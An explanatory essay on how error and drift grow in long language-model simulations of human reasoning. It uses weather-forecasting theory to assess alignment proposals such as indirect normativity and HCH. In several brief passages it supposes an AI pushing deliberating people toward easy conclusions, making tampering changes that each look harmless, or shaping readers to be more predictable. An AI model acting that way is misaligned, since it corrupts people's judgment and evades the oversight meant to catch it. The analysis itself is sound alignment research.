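# Drift and Error Growth in Long Simulations of Human Reasoning

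## Long simulations of human reasoning and the three sources of error

In a long simulation of human reasoning, a language model writes out, step by step, what a particular person or group might think over a period far longer than anyone has watched them think. Researchers already simulate ordinary behaviour this way. *E2Sim* (2026) simulates people's everyday lives, in one case for 60 days, with earlier events shaping later ones. In *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated five real office workers over an eight-hour day and compared the results with camera recordings of those workers.

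Some proposals for overseeing AI would use long simulations of human reasoning to settle hard questions, because a model can carry a person's deliberation further than the person has time for. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, for instance, Paul Christiano (2018) describes a person who can consult simulated copies of himself, each able to do the same, and considers this the best precise definition so far of "a human's enlightened judgment".

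Each step in a long simulation of human reasoning builds on the one before, so a small early error can affect every later step. Weather forecasts have the same structure, and meteorologists have spent decades working out where forecast errors come from and how fast they grow.

### How a model continues its own text

A language model takes a text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This process is called autoregressive generation.

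Suppose a simulation follows a hospital manager who has to decide whether to close a rural ward. The prompt describes her and the ward, and the model writes her first day of deliberation. The ward loses money, the next hospital is forty minutes away, and she wants to see the ambulance times before going further. The program feeds all of this text back to the model, which writes day two, when she looks at the times and finds them acceptable. On day three that finding is already in the text, so the model moves on to what should happen to the staff. The real manager might have telephoned a paramedic on day two and heard that the road floods every winter, but nothing on day three of the simulation brings up the ambulance times again.

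A run like this is called a rollout, and the target process is the real manager's thinking, which the rollout should follow. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) treats the loop as a random process whose state is the whole text so far. A doubt the manager never put into words can therefore affect day three only if the text gives some sign of it.

A simulation can go wrong within a few steps. In *CTE-Bench* (2026), language models simulate a piece of software by predicting its responses to 40 successive calls, and each prediction goes back into the input. In the median scenario, the first wrong response came at call 2 or 3, depending on the model. The best of the four models, DeepSeek V4-Flash, scored 66.9% over the first ten calls and 53.6% over calls 21 to 40. Inherited errors may not explain the whole drop, because later calls may be harder. Deliberation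 also differs from software in that it usually has no right answer at each step.

### Where the error comes from

Error here means the distance between the simulation and the target process at a given step. In *Forecast error growth*, Bach, Crisan and Ghil (2024) identify three sources of forecast error: the forecast starts from a slightly wrong state, the model differs from the system it models, and random influences differ between the forecast and reality.

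The hospital manager's rollout has all three sources of error. Suppose the prompt's writer didn't know that the manager once worked on the ward, and so left it out. This is initial-state error, because even a flawless model would start with an incomplete description of her.

Model error enters at every step because the model's rule for getting from one day to the next differs from the manager's. The simulated manager might, for example, accept a reassuring figure slightly more readily than the real one. Even a tiny daily bias can have a large effect over a long simulation. Suppose the real manager leans either toward closing the ward or toward keeping it, and has a 1% chance of switching each day, whichever way she leans. Over a very long period, she spends half her days on each side. Suppose the simulated manager has the same 1% chance of switching toward keeping the ward but a 3% chance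 of switching toward closing it. The model's daily switching probabilities are never off by more than two percentage points, but in the long run the simulated manager favours closing on 75% of days.

Liu, Zanna and Bruna (2026), in *Towards Infinitely Long Neural Simulations*, draw this distinction for neural networks that simulate physical systems. They use one number to measure how well the network predicts a single step from a realistic state, and another to measure how far its long-run behaviour is from the true behaviour. They also point out that the network is trained on real states, but its own outputs aren't guaranteed to stay among them. Once a rollout reaches unfamiliar states, the network's accuracy on familiar ones is weak evidence that its predictions are still accurate.

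Sampling noise comes from the random draw of each token. The temperature setting controls how often the draw departs from the most likely token. At a temperature of zero, sampling noise disappears, but the other two sources of error remain. At any higher temperature, even a perfect model has this kind of error. If the manager's own thinking depends partly on chance, her real path and a flawless simulation of it are two independent draws from the same distribution, and Bach and colleagues show that the expected squared distance between two such draws is twice the distribution's variance. Averaging a large number of runs halves that expected squared error but does not reduce any bias that all the runs share.

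The sources of error are hard to separate in practice because a correction to one can hide a fault in another. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjust the starting conditions of GraphCast, a neural network that forecasts the weather, until its ten-day forecast fits the weather that followed. This cuts the forecast's error by 86% on average. When they start a different network, Pangu-Weather, from the same adjusted conditions, its error falls by at most 21%. If the adjustments had only corrected errors in the starting conditions, both networks should have improved by similar amounts, so a good part of the adjustment was probably compensating for GraphCast's own faults. Adjusting the network instead of the starting conditions brought a similar improvement, so a better fit cannot show which of the two was wrong.

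A second model helps separate errors in the start from errors in the first model. Vonich and Hakim then adjusted both the start and the network, keeping a change to the start only if it improved both models' forecasts. The gap between the two models' average gains from the new starts shrank from 64% to 10%. By analogy, someone could rewrite the description of the hospital manager until the output matched her known decisions, and then mistake that description for an accurate one. Trying the description on a different language model would be a sensible check, though this is an inference from the weather case.

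### Error, drift and divergence

Drift is a systematic movement of the simulation away from the target process, in the same direction across runs. According to *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a plan for building AI around an imitation of one person, a one-time copy would tend to drift from the original unless it kept studying her. Divergence is the growing separation between two runs of the same model that began almost alike. It is easier to measure than error because it requires only two runs rather than access to the real person, so it is tempting to use it as a substitute.

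The spread between runs is a bad substitute for a measure of drift. Suppose the manager's real inclination to close the ward, on a scale from 0 to 1, stays at 0.50 throughout. Two runs start at 0.50 and 0.51, and the model's slant adds 0.01 a day to each. After 40 days they stand at 0.90 and 0.91, still only 0.01 apart, but both are wrong by at least 0.40. Sampling noise can also scatter the runs widely but evenly around the real path, which produces a large spread with no drift.

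Weather forecasts show a milder version of the false agreement. Bach and colleagues took forecasts for January 2007 from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs its model 50 times from slightly different starts. They measured the distance between pairs of runs and the distance from each run to a later reconstruction of the actual weather. In their fitted curves, the distance to the reconstruction levelled off at a considerably higher value than the distance between runs, and the term for model error was almost a fifth larger. Comparing runs of one model with each other tends to miss the model's faults because the runs share them.

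Cheng and colleagues' simulated office workers varied too little from day to day. On a standard measure of mismatch between two patterns of activity, where zero means identical, one real person's days differed from each other by 0.097 on average. When the model worked from a name alone, or from a description or examples of the person's behaviour, the simulated days differed from each other by only 0.043 to 0.064. Yet their division of time among activities differed from the real one by 0.19 to 0.24. The study covers five people and six kinds of activity, all of it outward behaviour, so its bearing on reasoning is indirect. *E2Sim*'s 60-day run had fewer near-duplicate actions than four simpler methods and more event threads that its evaluator judged meaningful, but these results don't establish accuracy either, because a run can achieve both without resembling any real person's sixty days.

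### One equation and three regimes

The simplest account of how error changes follows a single number, e(n), the size of the error after n steps:

e(n+1) = a e(n) + b

Here a is the factor by which one step multiplies the existing error, and b is the new error that the step adds. Initial-state error enters as e(0), and model error enters mainly as b.

Bach and colleagues credit the meteorologist C. E. Leith with a continuous version of this form from 1978, in which squared forecast error grows at a rate equal to a multiple of its current size plus a constant for model error. *Model error and sequential data assimilation. A deterministic formulation* (2008) similarly splits small errors into the initial error as it has evolved and the error the model has added since. *WM-Quant* (2026), a paper on neural networks that predict how an environment will change, calls the same two terms "propagated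 error" and "new error".

Start from e(0) = 0.01 and run the equation for 50 steps. The values of a and b are illustrations, not measurements.

| Regime | a | b | Error at step 10 | Step 25 | Step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifying | 1.1 | 0 | 0.026 | 0.11 | 1.17 |
| Accumulating | 1 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Settling | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.069 | 0.094 | 0.0995 |

In the amplifying regime, a is above 1 and the initial error alone is enough to ruin the run. That error doubles about every seven steps, so halving it at the start delays the failure by only about seven steps. In the accumulating regime, old errors neither grow nor fade, and each step adds 0.01. In the settling regime, a is below 1. Each step removes a tenth of the existing error and adds b, until the two balance at an error of b/(1 − a), which here is 0.1. Reducing the initial error makes no lasting difference in this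 regime, but halving b halves the level at which the error settles.

In the step 10 column, the amplifying run has by far the smallest error, and its error stays below the accumulating run's until step 39. Someone choosing among the three runs after a ten-step trial would therefore pick the one that ends with the largest error.

The regimes can also combine. With a = 1.1 and b = 0.01 the error at step 50 is about 12.8, because each new error starts growing as soon as it arrives. The run behaves almost as if its initial error had been 0.11. Early on, however, the two kinds of error grow differently: Vannitsem (2017), in *Predictability of large-scale atmospheric motions*, reports roughly exponential growth for initial-state error in atmospheric models, and slower, polynomial growth for model error over short times. (Forecasters express the long-run exponential rate as a Lyapunov exponent.)

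The equation puts no ceiling on error, but real error stops growing at saturation, when the simulation is no closer to its target than two randomly chosen states are to each other. The equation also adds errors as if they all pushed in the same direction, which suits drift but badly overstates sampling noise, because independent errors mostly cancel. With a = 1, fifty independent errors of 0.01, each equally likely to be positive or negative, typically sum to about 0.07 in size, while the equation gives 0.5.

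*WM-Quant* points out that language models turn their output into discrete tokens at every step, so a small internal error disappears if the program draws the same token anyway. An error large enough to change the token puts a different word into the text, where it stays. A single fixed value of a therefore describes this behavior only roughly.

The result also depends on which measure of error e(n) stands for. In one version of the office simulation, Cheng and colleagues picked each activity from statistics of the person's real days instead of leaving the choice to the model. The mismatch in time use fell to 0.010, but the simulated days contained 38 more switches of activity than the real ones, which averaged about 27.

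### Weather terms and their counterparts

Any comparison between a forecast and a simulated deliberation uses four terms from forecasting, which have much the same meaning across the forecasting sciences. In *The ecological forecast limit revisited* (2024), for example, a model produces estimates of a system's state, and the verification is the best available approximation to the true value. These terms apply to simulated reasoning only by analogy, and their usage there isn't settled.

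| Term | In weather forecasting | In simulated reasoning | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Temperature, wind, pressure and so on at every grid point | The whole text so far, standing in for what the person knows and believes | Partial: the text leaves out much of the person |
| Model | Physical equations, or a neural network trained on past weather | The language model with its instructions | Good |
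| Observation | A reading from a station, balloon or satellite | An answer or decision from the real person during the run | Partial: the question itself may change her mind |
| Verification | The weather that actually occurred, as later measurements show it | What the person would have concluded | Worst of the four |

Forecasters use observations to correct a running forecast, a practice called data assimilation, and a simulation of human reasoning could conceivably be corrected in a similar way by consulting a real person. Verification is harder, because a forecast can be checked against the weather that follows, but there is no record of a deliberation that never took place. If a rollout covers a thousand years of thought, no human could ever produce one. Real people can verify only short stretches, and over a short stretch, a run headed for a large error may still look like the best one.

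## Oversight proposals that depend on long simulated deliberation

Nobody can yet write down everything a powerful AI ought to value. Indirect normativity is the attempt to specify those values by describing something that would determine them. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. In the versions developed by AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, the main such condition is time to think.

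### A person, a computer and a number

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make the idea precise enough to write as code. The definition begins with H, a mathematical model of one particular person. The definition specifies H as the result of a brute-force search for a model that explains neuroimaging data from that person. No real computer could finish the search, but the definition only has to specify what the search would return.

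The definition then connects H to T, an idealized computer with no limit on memory or running time. The simulated person can write programs for T and read the results for as long as he likes. In *formalizing value extrapolation*, a short summary of the proposal, Christiano expects the simulated person to start by building a pleasant workplace and a community to work with. Its members could be copies of himself, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed by simulating whole worlds like Earth.

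When the deliberation ends, it outputs a single number, U, and the AI's goal is to maximize U. U depends on the AI's behaviour because the people inside T can simulate the AI, look at what it does and set U accordingly.

The AI needs only reasonable beliefs about U and never has to run the simulation, much as a spectator can expect a grandmaster to beat a beginner without foreseeing the moves. An AI that could follow human reasoning would expect torture to lower U, for instance, because people expect that too. Under Christiano's proposal, an AI that couldn't follow human reasoning could still use the models people already have of each other, perhaps by asking them. But a reader of *formalizing value extrapolation* pointed out that this may be difficult. If the brain data in the definition were replaced with a scrambled code from which only a brute-force search could recover it, U would be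 the same number and people could still guess that torture lowers it, but an AI with only the definition to go on couldn't. The original brain data might be almost as opaque to an AI with limited computing power. To use people's models of each other, the AI would first need a usable model of a person, and the reader didn't see how asking could work when nobody knows how to define torture formally.

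Christiano claimed that the proposal was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

An AI's estimate of U can be wrong because the AI is trying to predict a definite process. It is harder to say what it means for the process itself to go wrong. Even with a flawless H, the simulated person could change over the centuries into someone whose conclusions the original would reject. But the process defines U, so its result can't be wrong by that definition. To call the change drift, we need a target outside the definition. The natural candidate is what the person would conclude after reflecting well, but that is what the definition was meant to supply.

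Readers of the summary suggested several ways the person might change. One thought the simulation might be chaotic, because he has to create his surroundings from nothing and his first choices shape his later ones. He could invent an attractive companion, then something more absorbing, and put off the question forever. He would also have to keep his values steady while organizing a society of uploaded minds, which another reader thought was far too hard for one person. Christiano conceded that values might change, and added that the person might well revise his view of how much hypothetical people matter after discovering that he exists only in a hypothetical.

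Chaos in the simulation would not by itself make the proposal fail. If the effect of a trivial early choice doubled every year, a difference of one part in a million would reach full size in about 20 years, well within the hundred years that an informal version of the proposal allows. The details of two runs would then have nothing in common, but the runs might still end with the same view of what the AI should do, just as two different winters are both cold. The proposal needs that conclusion to be stable, and the definition does not guarantee that it will be.

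### Humans consulting copies of themselves

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", replaces one very long deliberation with many short ones. Christiano uses this scheme of simulated copies to define a person's enlightened judgment. A person called Hugh receives a question and can ask a machine further questions. The machine answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine, so each question goes to another simulated Hugh, who can ask questions of his own.

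Each Hugh has to pass down smaller questions than the one he received, because if every copy passes his question on unchanged, none of them ever works on it. A Hugh who can't prove a theorem might see that three lemmas would be enough and ask for a proof of each separately, and the Hugh who gets the first lemma can split it again. Eventually the pieces are easy enough to answer directly, and the copies pass their answers back up.

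If each copy has one day and can ask ten questions, a tree with ten levels contains about 1.1 billion copies and does about three million years of work, although no copy thinks for longer than a day. When asked what such a tree could do, Christiano guessed that it could roughly get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the model were strengthened somewhat, and noted that most people are less optimistic. The questioner replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

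In a tree this size, the copies must catch each other's errors. If each copy has a 1% chance of making an error, and any error spoils the final answer, a tree of three levels gives the right answer 33% of the time and a tree of four levels about once in 70,000 tries. Asking three copies the same question and taking the majority answer cuts a 10% error rate to 2.8%, but only if their errors are independent. Because every copy is Hugh, all three will make the same error where he has a blind spot, and the error rate will stay at 10%.

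The definition also has a logical gap, because it may have several solutions or none. It defines HCH as a fixed point, meaning a way of answering questions that stays the same when Hugh answers with access to it. If Hugh always repeats what the machine tells him on some yes-or-no question, "yes" and "no" are both consistent solutions, but neither is if he always contradicts it. A more worrying possibility, raised in the discussion of *Humans Consulting HCH*, is a universal answer that persuades whoever reads it to give the same answer. Christiano agreed that the definition doesn't single out one solution when chains of questions can go on forever, and that someone would have to rule out a bad one. A finite tree mostly avoids the problem, because the copies at the bottom answer unaided and all the answers above follow from theirs.

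Nobody can simulate Hugh perfectly, so any practical version of HCH would use a predictor, such as a language model. Christiano distinguishes two ways to use it. The predictor could forecast the ideal HCH's answer in a single step, or it could predict what each Hugh would say after reading answers that it also predicted. The second approach is easier to build, but Christiano expects it to predict less well. It is also like a rollout, except that it branches, because the model's output at one level becomes its input at the next and it can introduce errors at each level.

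### Patterns that repair themselves

An attractor is a set of states that many different runs move toward and then stay in. In HCH the states are messages, and a set of messages is an attractor if a person who reads one message in the set writes another message in the set.

The clearest case is the first question each copy asks. The copy has received no answers yet, so its question depends only on the one it was given, and the sequence of first questions comes from applying a single function repeatedly. The answers passed back up are less simple because each copy combines them with its own question, so no small set of answers could trap every copy regardless of what it was asked. A pattern can still have a high chance of surviving each level. In a shallow tree, only patterns that are very likely to survive each level matter. A pattern with a 90% chance of surviving each level has a 35% chance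 of lasting ten levels, while one with a 99% chance has a 90% chance of lasting that long.

A durable attractor repairs itself. When a message departs slightly from the pattern, ordinary human tendencies push the next message back toward it. A sequence of flashing lights that compels the viewer to reproduce it would make a poor attractor, because one small copying mistake would break it. The likely candidates are more mundane. Framing a problem one way encourages more thinking in the same frame, and a sad message tends to get a sad reply. People also find it hard not to pass on a seductive conspiracy theory or an argument that everyone should be working on something else.

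None of these patterns requires malice, and a habit of careful argument could sustain itself in the same way. But a pattern survives because of how people respond to it, which is only loosely connected to whether it is true. In the simple error equation, a run near an attractor is in the settling regime with respect to the pattern, since each step removes part of any deviation from it. The run may still stay at a large, constant distance from good reasoning. Runs that have fallen into the same attractor also agree with each other, and an observer could easily mistake this agreement for a sign that they are right.

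People outside HCH get stuck too, but the design of HCH probably makes this worse. A copy can pass far less to another copy in writing than a person carries in memory from one day to the next, so doubts and half-formed objections tend to get lost. Each copy is also under some pressure to return an answer rather than describe its confusion. And because every copy has the same psychology, a framing that captures one won't seem odd to the others. A copy that knows all this might ask other copies for the arguments most likely to change its mind, but that request also selects for whatever is best at capturing copies.

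Some of these features are optional. The simulation could contain a group of different people writing to a shared forum. The copies could also work as a relay, with each one reading its predecessor's best thoughts on a problem and spending its turn improving them. No copy would then have to produce a finished answer, but the relay would again be a single long run, since a million two-week turns come to about 38,000 years.

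### Would our own research end up in the same place?

One reply to the attractor argument is that if people could plausibly solve the alignment problem (getting AI systems to do what we want), then a reliable enough imitation of them would solve it too, given more time. On this view, if the imitation is bound to end in a bad attractor, then our own research is too, and using the imitation leaves us no worse off.

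This reply is hard to refute for an exact imitation in the same circumstances, though it shows only that the imitation would do no worse than the people it copies, not that it would succeed. But the reply depends heavily on the imitation being exact, and no language model is an exact imitation.

Suppose a researcher has a 0.1% chance each day of falling into an unproductive line of thought and, once stuck, a 1% chance each day of getting out because an experiment fails or a colleague objects. Over the long run, she spends about 9% of her days stuck. A simulation with the same daily chance of getting stuck has no way out if its text contains no failed experiments or colleagues. It has a 63% chance of being stuck after 1,000 days and a 97% chance after ten years. As with the hospital manager's small daily bias, a test of daily accuracy would barely detect the difference.

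The imitation may also have attractors of its own, states it drifts toward even when the people it imitates would not. Training a model to predict people doesn't tell it which of their features matter, so it may copy their phrasing closely but their willingness to abandon a bad idea only roughly. If training rewards the model for accurately predicting people who read its output, it can score better by writing things that make them more predictable. Averaging over many runs wouldn't remove a mistaken argument that the model converges on in every run.

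So the reply holds only in a weaker form. An imperfect imitation is about as safe as our own research if the model adds only weak attractors and can escape the human ones about as well as we can. Both conditions are empirical, and researchers have begun to measure attractors in language models. A system could also ask the real person whenever it is unsure what she would say, which would restore some of the outside interruptions.

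### From hypothetical to actual deliberation

Christiano later abandoned the hypothetical person. An AI able to acquire power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition, and hypothetical people in a very strange situation might reach conclusions that real people wouldn't. His newer proposal takes values from what real people conclude. Under this proposal, the AI should keep people safe, let them deliberate however they want, preserve as many options as possible, and act on any conclusions they reach.

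This gives up a useful protection. The simulated person of 2012 could be sealed off from the AI, but real people live alongside it, and an AI whose goal is whatever they end up concluding has a reason to push them toward something easy. Christiano's answer is to score the deliberation as it goes along. After each short period, say an hour, the person considers who they have become and estimates how much of their value was lost in the change, from 0% to 100%. Much later, when people understand everything the original AI understood, they give a final score S for how well things turned out, also from 0% to 100%. The utility is the product of S and the fraction preserved in every period:

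U = S × (1 − l₁) × (1 − l₂) × … × (1 − lₙ)

Here l₁ is the fraction lost in the first hour, l₂ the fraction lost in the second, and so on. The formula multiplies the hourly scores so that a single loss of 100% makes the whole utility zero, as when an AI kills the person and replaces them with a robot accomplice. If the formula averaged the scores instead, one terrible hour among 10,000 perfect ones would barely change the result.

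The same property makes the formula very sensitive to small, steady losses. A loss of 0.01% an hour leaves about 37% of the original after 10,000 hours, or roughly fourteen months.

| Loss per hour | Left after 10,000 hours | After 10 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 37% | 0.016% | Practically nothing |
| 0.001% | 90% | 42% | 0.016% |
| 0.0001% | 99% | 92% | 42% |

To keep even 92% of the value over ten years, people would have to lose no more than one part in a million per hour, and it's doubtful that anyone could detect a loss that small. A person who rounds an hourly loss of 0.01% down to zero will report that nothing has gone wrong, although nearly two-thirds of the value disappears in fourteen months. Rounding up instead would make them report a serious loss that never happened. Each hour's person also assesses the next, so a long series of acceptable steps can end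 with someone the first person would have rejected.

The formula can also favor stopping too early. At a loss of 0.01% an hour, 10,000 hours of deliberation with a final score of 90% give a utility of 0.33. Stopping after 5,000 hours with a final score of 60% gives 0.36, so an AI maximizing this product would prefer the shorter and worse deliberation. Christiano expected many problems with this way of combining the numbers, though he thought the general direction was promising.

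The hourly scores are mainly meant to catch tampering. Christiano hopes that any interference large enough to corrupt the final judgment would get a local score near zero. This requires the scorer to understand whatever the AI understands about the situation. Otherwise, the AI could make changes that look harmless in each hour but add up over time. Christiano regards this local understanding as the core of the safety problem.

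Real deliberation reduces the dependence on long rollouts but does not eliminate it. The AI still has to form expectations about people far in the future, but only abstract ones, because keeping people safe is a good policy under almost any guess about what they will want. Christiano also wants those future people to resemble real ones closely, so that nobody reasons differently after discovering that they are hypothetical. However, he thinks most people would probably move to emulations eventually, partly for speed, and the accuracy of a long simulation would then matter again. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* depends on imitation from the start, but with regular updates from the original person, the copy's drift matters between updates rather than over the whole deliberation.

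### Reflection without a single endpoint

Even a perfectly faithful deliberation may not lead to a single conclusion. On one view of ethics, often called idealizing subjectivism, what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of that person would value. The idealization is needed because people have conflicting desires and intuitions rather than a fixed list of goals that an AI could read. Reflection has to settle these conflicts, and the order of a person's experiences may affect how it does so. Two versions of the same person could eventually read all the same books and still end up with different values. One who reads a persuasive novel about selfishness early on might become an egoist and interpret everything afterwards in that light, while one who reads it after years of charity work might find it silly.

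A simple random process shows how this could work. Suppose the hospital manager starts with one consideration for closing the ward and one against. Each new consideration she notices favours closing with a probability equal to the share of her existing considerations that do. Her view soon steadies, and after a few thousand considerations it hardly moves. But if she could start again many times, the shares at which she settled would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A quarter of the runs would end with more than 75% of the considerations in favour of closing, and another quarter with less than 25%. The average over all the runs is one half, which describes almost none of them. (Mathematicians know this process as Pólya's urn.)

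Neither more time nor a better simulation would show which path of reflection is right. Asking the person which kind of reflection she endorses may not settle it, because she may be torn or mistaken about that too. Asking what she would endorse after reflecting is circular, and it is also a weak test, because a successfully brainwashed person would endorse the brainwashing. Adding supervisors doesn't obviously end the regress either. If ten copies should spend a thousand years checking each step, it's hard to say why it shouldn't be a hundred copies.

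Most reasonable paths of deliberation may converge, at least on the most important questions. Even partial agreement would be useful. For example, hardly any version of a person would want to devote the world's resources to something plainly pointless. Where the paths diverge, two faithful simulations can reach opposite conclusions without either being in error, so the difference between their conclusions no longer measures a fault in the model. A real person follows only one path, so nobody can observe how widely her conclusions would have varied.

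## How weather forecasters measure the growth of error

The atmosphere also takes only one path, so forecasters can't rerun a January from a slightly different start to see how the weather would have differed. They rerun their models instead. Over sixty years, they have found ways to tell how much of a forecast's error comes from the weather's instability and how much comes from faults in the model.

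### Three equations and a growth rate

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, simulated a layer of fluid warmed from below with three equations:

dX/dt = 10(Y − X),  dY/dt = X(28 − Z) − Y,  dZ/dt = XY − (8/3)Z

X measures how strongly the fluid circulates, Y measures the temperature difference between its rising and sinking parts, and Z measures how far the temperature profile from bottom to top departs from a straight line. The equations contain no randomness, yet the simulated fluid kept reversing direction at irregular intervals without settling into a cycle.

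Lorenz proved that this kind of motion is unstable. If a bounded system keeps returning close to its earlier states but never repeats itself, two states that differ imperceptibly can end up far apart. He also found that each peak in Z almost exactly determined the next one. He idealized this relation as a rule for numbers between 0 and 1 that doubles a number below 1/2 and replaces a number above 1/2 with twice its distance from 1. If two sequences start at 0.300 and 0.301, the gap between them doubles at each of the first seven steps and reaches 0.128. At the eighth step it grows only to 0.144, because the two numbers are now on opposite sides of 1/2 and the rule doubles only the smaller one.

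While a gap d is still small, it grows on average as

d(t) = d(0) exp(λt)

where λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which two almost identical states separate. A positive λ in a system whose states stay within bounds is the usual mark of chaos. The doubling time is ln 2 / λ. In Lorenz's idealized rule the gap doubles once per step, so λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step.

*Analysis of model error in forecast errors of extended atmospheric Lorenz 05* (Bednář and Kantz, 2024) uses an error growth rate of 0.35 a day for real forecasts, so errors double about every two days. At that rate, an error of 1 metre in the height of a pressure surface grows to 33 metres after ten days.

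An average rate of error growth can mislead, though. Ziehmann-Schlumbohm, Fraedrich and Smith (1995) argue in *Ein internes Vorhersagbarkeitsexperiment im Lorenz-Modell* that the average doubling time for errors in the Lorenz model need not be typical, because some starting states are much more predictable than others.

### Running the same model twice

The simplest way to measure this growth is an identical-twin experiment. A forecaster runs one model twice, changes the starting state very slightly for the second run, and records the distance between the runs at each step. Both runs use the same equations, so the distance contains no model error.

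Lorenz (1982), in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, recounts the early results. Small errors in his own 28-variable model of 1965 doubled in about four days on average, but the rate varied greatly with the weather. A 1966 report on three larger models settled on a doubling time of five days. According to *Lorenz's View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere*, the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts comes from that five-day figure, not from the three equations of 1963, which set no precise limit. By 1969, a model with moisture and nine vertical levels had lowered the estimate to three days.

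The estimates tended to shrink as the models became more realistic, which shows a weakness in the method. Twin simulations measure how unstable the model is, and a model without thunderstorms may well be more stable than the atmosphere.

### Lorenz's two curves

The 1982 paper avoids part of this problem by using existing forecasts. Every day the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made forecasts for one to ten days ahead. So on a Tuesday it had two slightly different descriptions of that day's weather, Monday's one-day forecast and the analysis, which is the centre's best estimate of the actual state. Monday's forecast continues from the first description and Tuesday's forecast starts from the second, with the same model, so their predictions for Wednesday and later days form a twin experiment without extra model runs.

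Lorenz studied the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, which has about half the atmosphere's mass below it, over 100 days in the winter of 1980–81. He drew two kinds of curve. The twin curve shows how the typical difference between successive forecasts for the same day grows as both are made further in advance. The error curve shows how the typical difference between a forecast and the later analysis grows.

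At the same size of error, the error curve rose about twice as fast as the twin curve. If the true laws of the atmosphere had replaced the model partway through a forecast, the error from then on would have followed a twin curve, because only chaos would have enlarged it. The extra steepness is therefore an estimate of how much of the error growth a better model could remove. This assumes that the model is about as unstable as the real atmosphere.

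Lorenz saw an optimistic and a pessimistic way to interpret the gap. In the optimistic case, better models would lower the error curve to the twin curve, and skilful forecasts more than two weeks ahead should eventually become possible. In the pessimistic case, better models would also be more unstable, so the twin curve would rise to the error curve and the gains would be modest. His best estimate was that ten-day forecasts could become as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time even if one-day forecasts didn't improve. Halving the one-day error would add about two more days.

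He also acknowledged that one winter is a small sample and that, where observations were sparse, the analyses leaned toward the previous forecast, which makes a model look better than it is. Using a language model to help reconstruct what a real person was thinking would introduce the same bias.

The doubling times below apply to small errors. The last two are converted from published growth rates and come from fits with an extra term for newly added error, so they aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

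| Forecasts | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, winter 1980–81, whole globe | 2.40 days | Lorenz |
| The same, after correcting the forecasts' mean and variance | 2.16 days | Lorenz |
| The same correction, Northern Hemisphere only | 1.85 days | Lorenz |
| ECMWF, 1987–2011, Northern Hemisphere | 2.0 days | Bednář and Kantz |
| ECMWF, January 2007, whole globe | 2.3 days | Bach and colleagues |

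Forecasters still use the method. Magnusson (2026), in *Perspective Paper on Lorenz (1982)*, applies it to recent ECMWF forecasts and finds that quality has improved substantially since 1982, although considerable errors remain in near-surface variables.

### A growth law with a source and a ceiling

To get numbers from the two curves, forecasters fit a law to them:

dE/dt = (αE + S)(1 − E/E∞)

E is the typical size of the error. The rate α says how fast existing error amplifies, S is the new error that enters each day even when the forecast is otherwise perfect, and E∞ is the saturation level, where growth stops. Dalcher and Kalnay put the law together in 1987 from C. E. Leith's growth term and source, which match the one-number error equation, and the ceiling in Lorenz's 1982 paper. (They wrote it for squared error, which doubles the value of α.)

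A plot of the daily increase in error against the size of the error shows the fit most clearly. The curve meets the vertical axis at S, rises at first with a slope close to α, then bends over and returns to zero at E∞. Lorenz's version had no S. His twin differences fell close to a parabola that returned to zero at about 110 metres, while the forecast errors were approaching a higher limit because the model's average weather differed from the real average.

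Bednář and Kantz fitted the law to 25 years of ECMWF forecasts with α fixed at 0.35 a day. Between 1987 and 2011 the error at the start of a forecast fell from about 16 metres to 6, and S fell from 5.6 metres a day to 3.4. Lorenz's ceiling of 110 metres, used here only for illustration, allows a rough estimate of how much each improvement helped.

| Error at the start | S | Time to reach half the ceiling |
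|---|---|---|
| 16 m | 5.6 m a day | 3.3 days |
| 16 m | 3.4 m a day | 3.8 days |
| 6 m | 5.6 m a day | 4.5 days |
| 6 m | 3.4 m a day | 5.4 days |

In this calculation, better starting conditions improved forecasts more than a better model did, but they also changed the balance between the two sources of error early in a forecast. In 1987, existing error initially grew by 5.6 metres a day, and new error added the same amount. In 2011, existing error initially grew by 2.1 metres a day, while new error added 3.4.

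Twin curves tend to fit best with some S even when both runs use exactly the same equations, because errors at small scales keep feeding into the large ones. S therefore doesn't measure model error alone, although Bednář and Kantz describe its fall as a 40% reduction in model error. In the ECMWF data, S for the twin curve stayed near 2.8 metres a day throughout. Subtracting that from the error curve's S leaves 2.8 metres a day in 1987 and only 0.6 in 2011. This crude subtraction suggests that the model's own contribution fell by much more than 40%. Over the same period, the small errors in the twin curves came to grow faster, so both of Lorenz's readings were partly right.

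Which source of forecast error looks largest also depends on what the forecaster measures. Orrell (2002), in *Role of the metric in forecast error growth*, notes that errors in 500-hectopascal height can double in a day and a half or less, which makes chaos look like the main source. When forecasters measure error as total energy, most of it comes from the model.

### Why small scales cap the horizon

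If error grew purely exponentially, forecasting would have no final limit. Each tenfold cut in the starting error would extend the forecast by the same amount, about 6.6 days at a growth rate of 0.35 a day, and enough cuts would extend it by a year. In 1969 Lorenz argued that forecasts of the atmosphere do have a limit, because error grows faster at smaller scales. Errors in a thunderstorm double in hours or less. They soon make the storm's details unpredictable, then disturb the weather system around it, and after a day or so produce large-scale errors comparable to those from poor observations.

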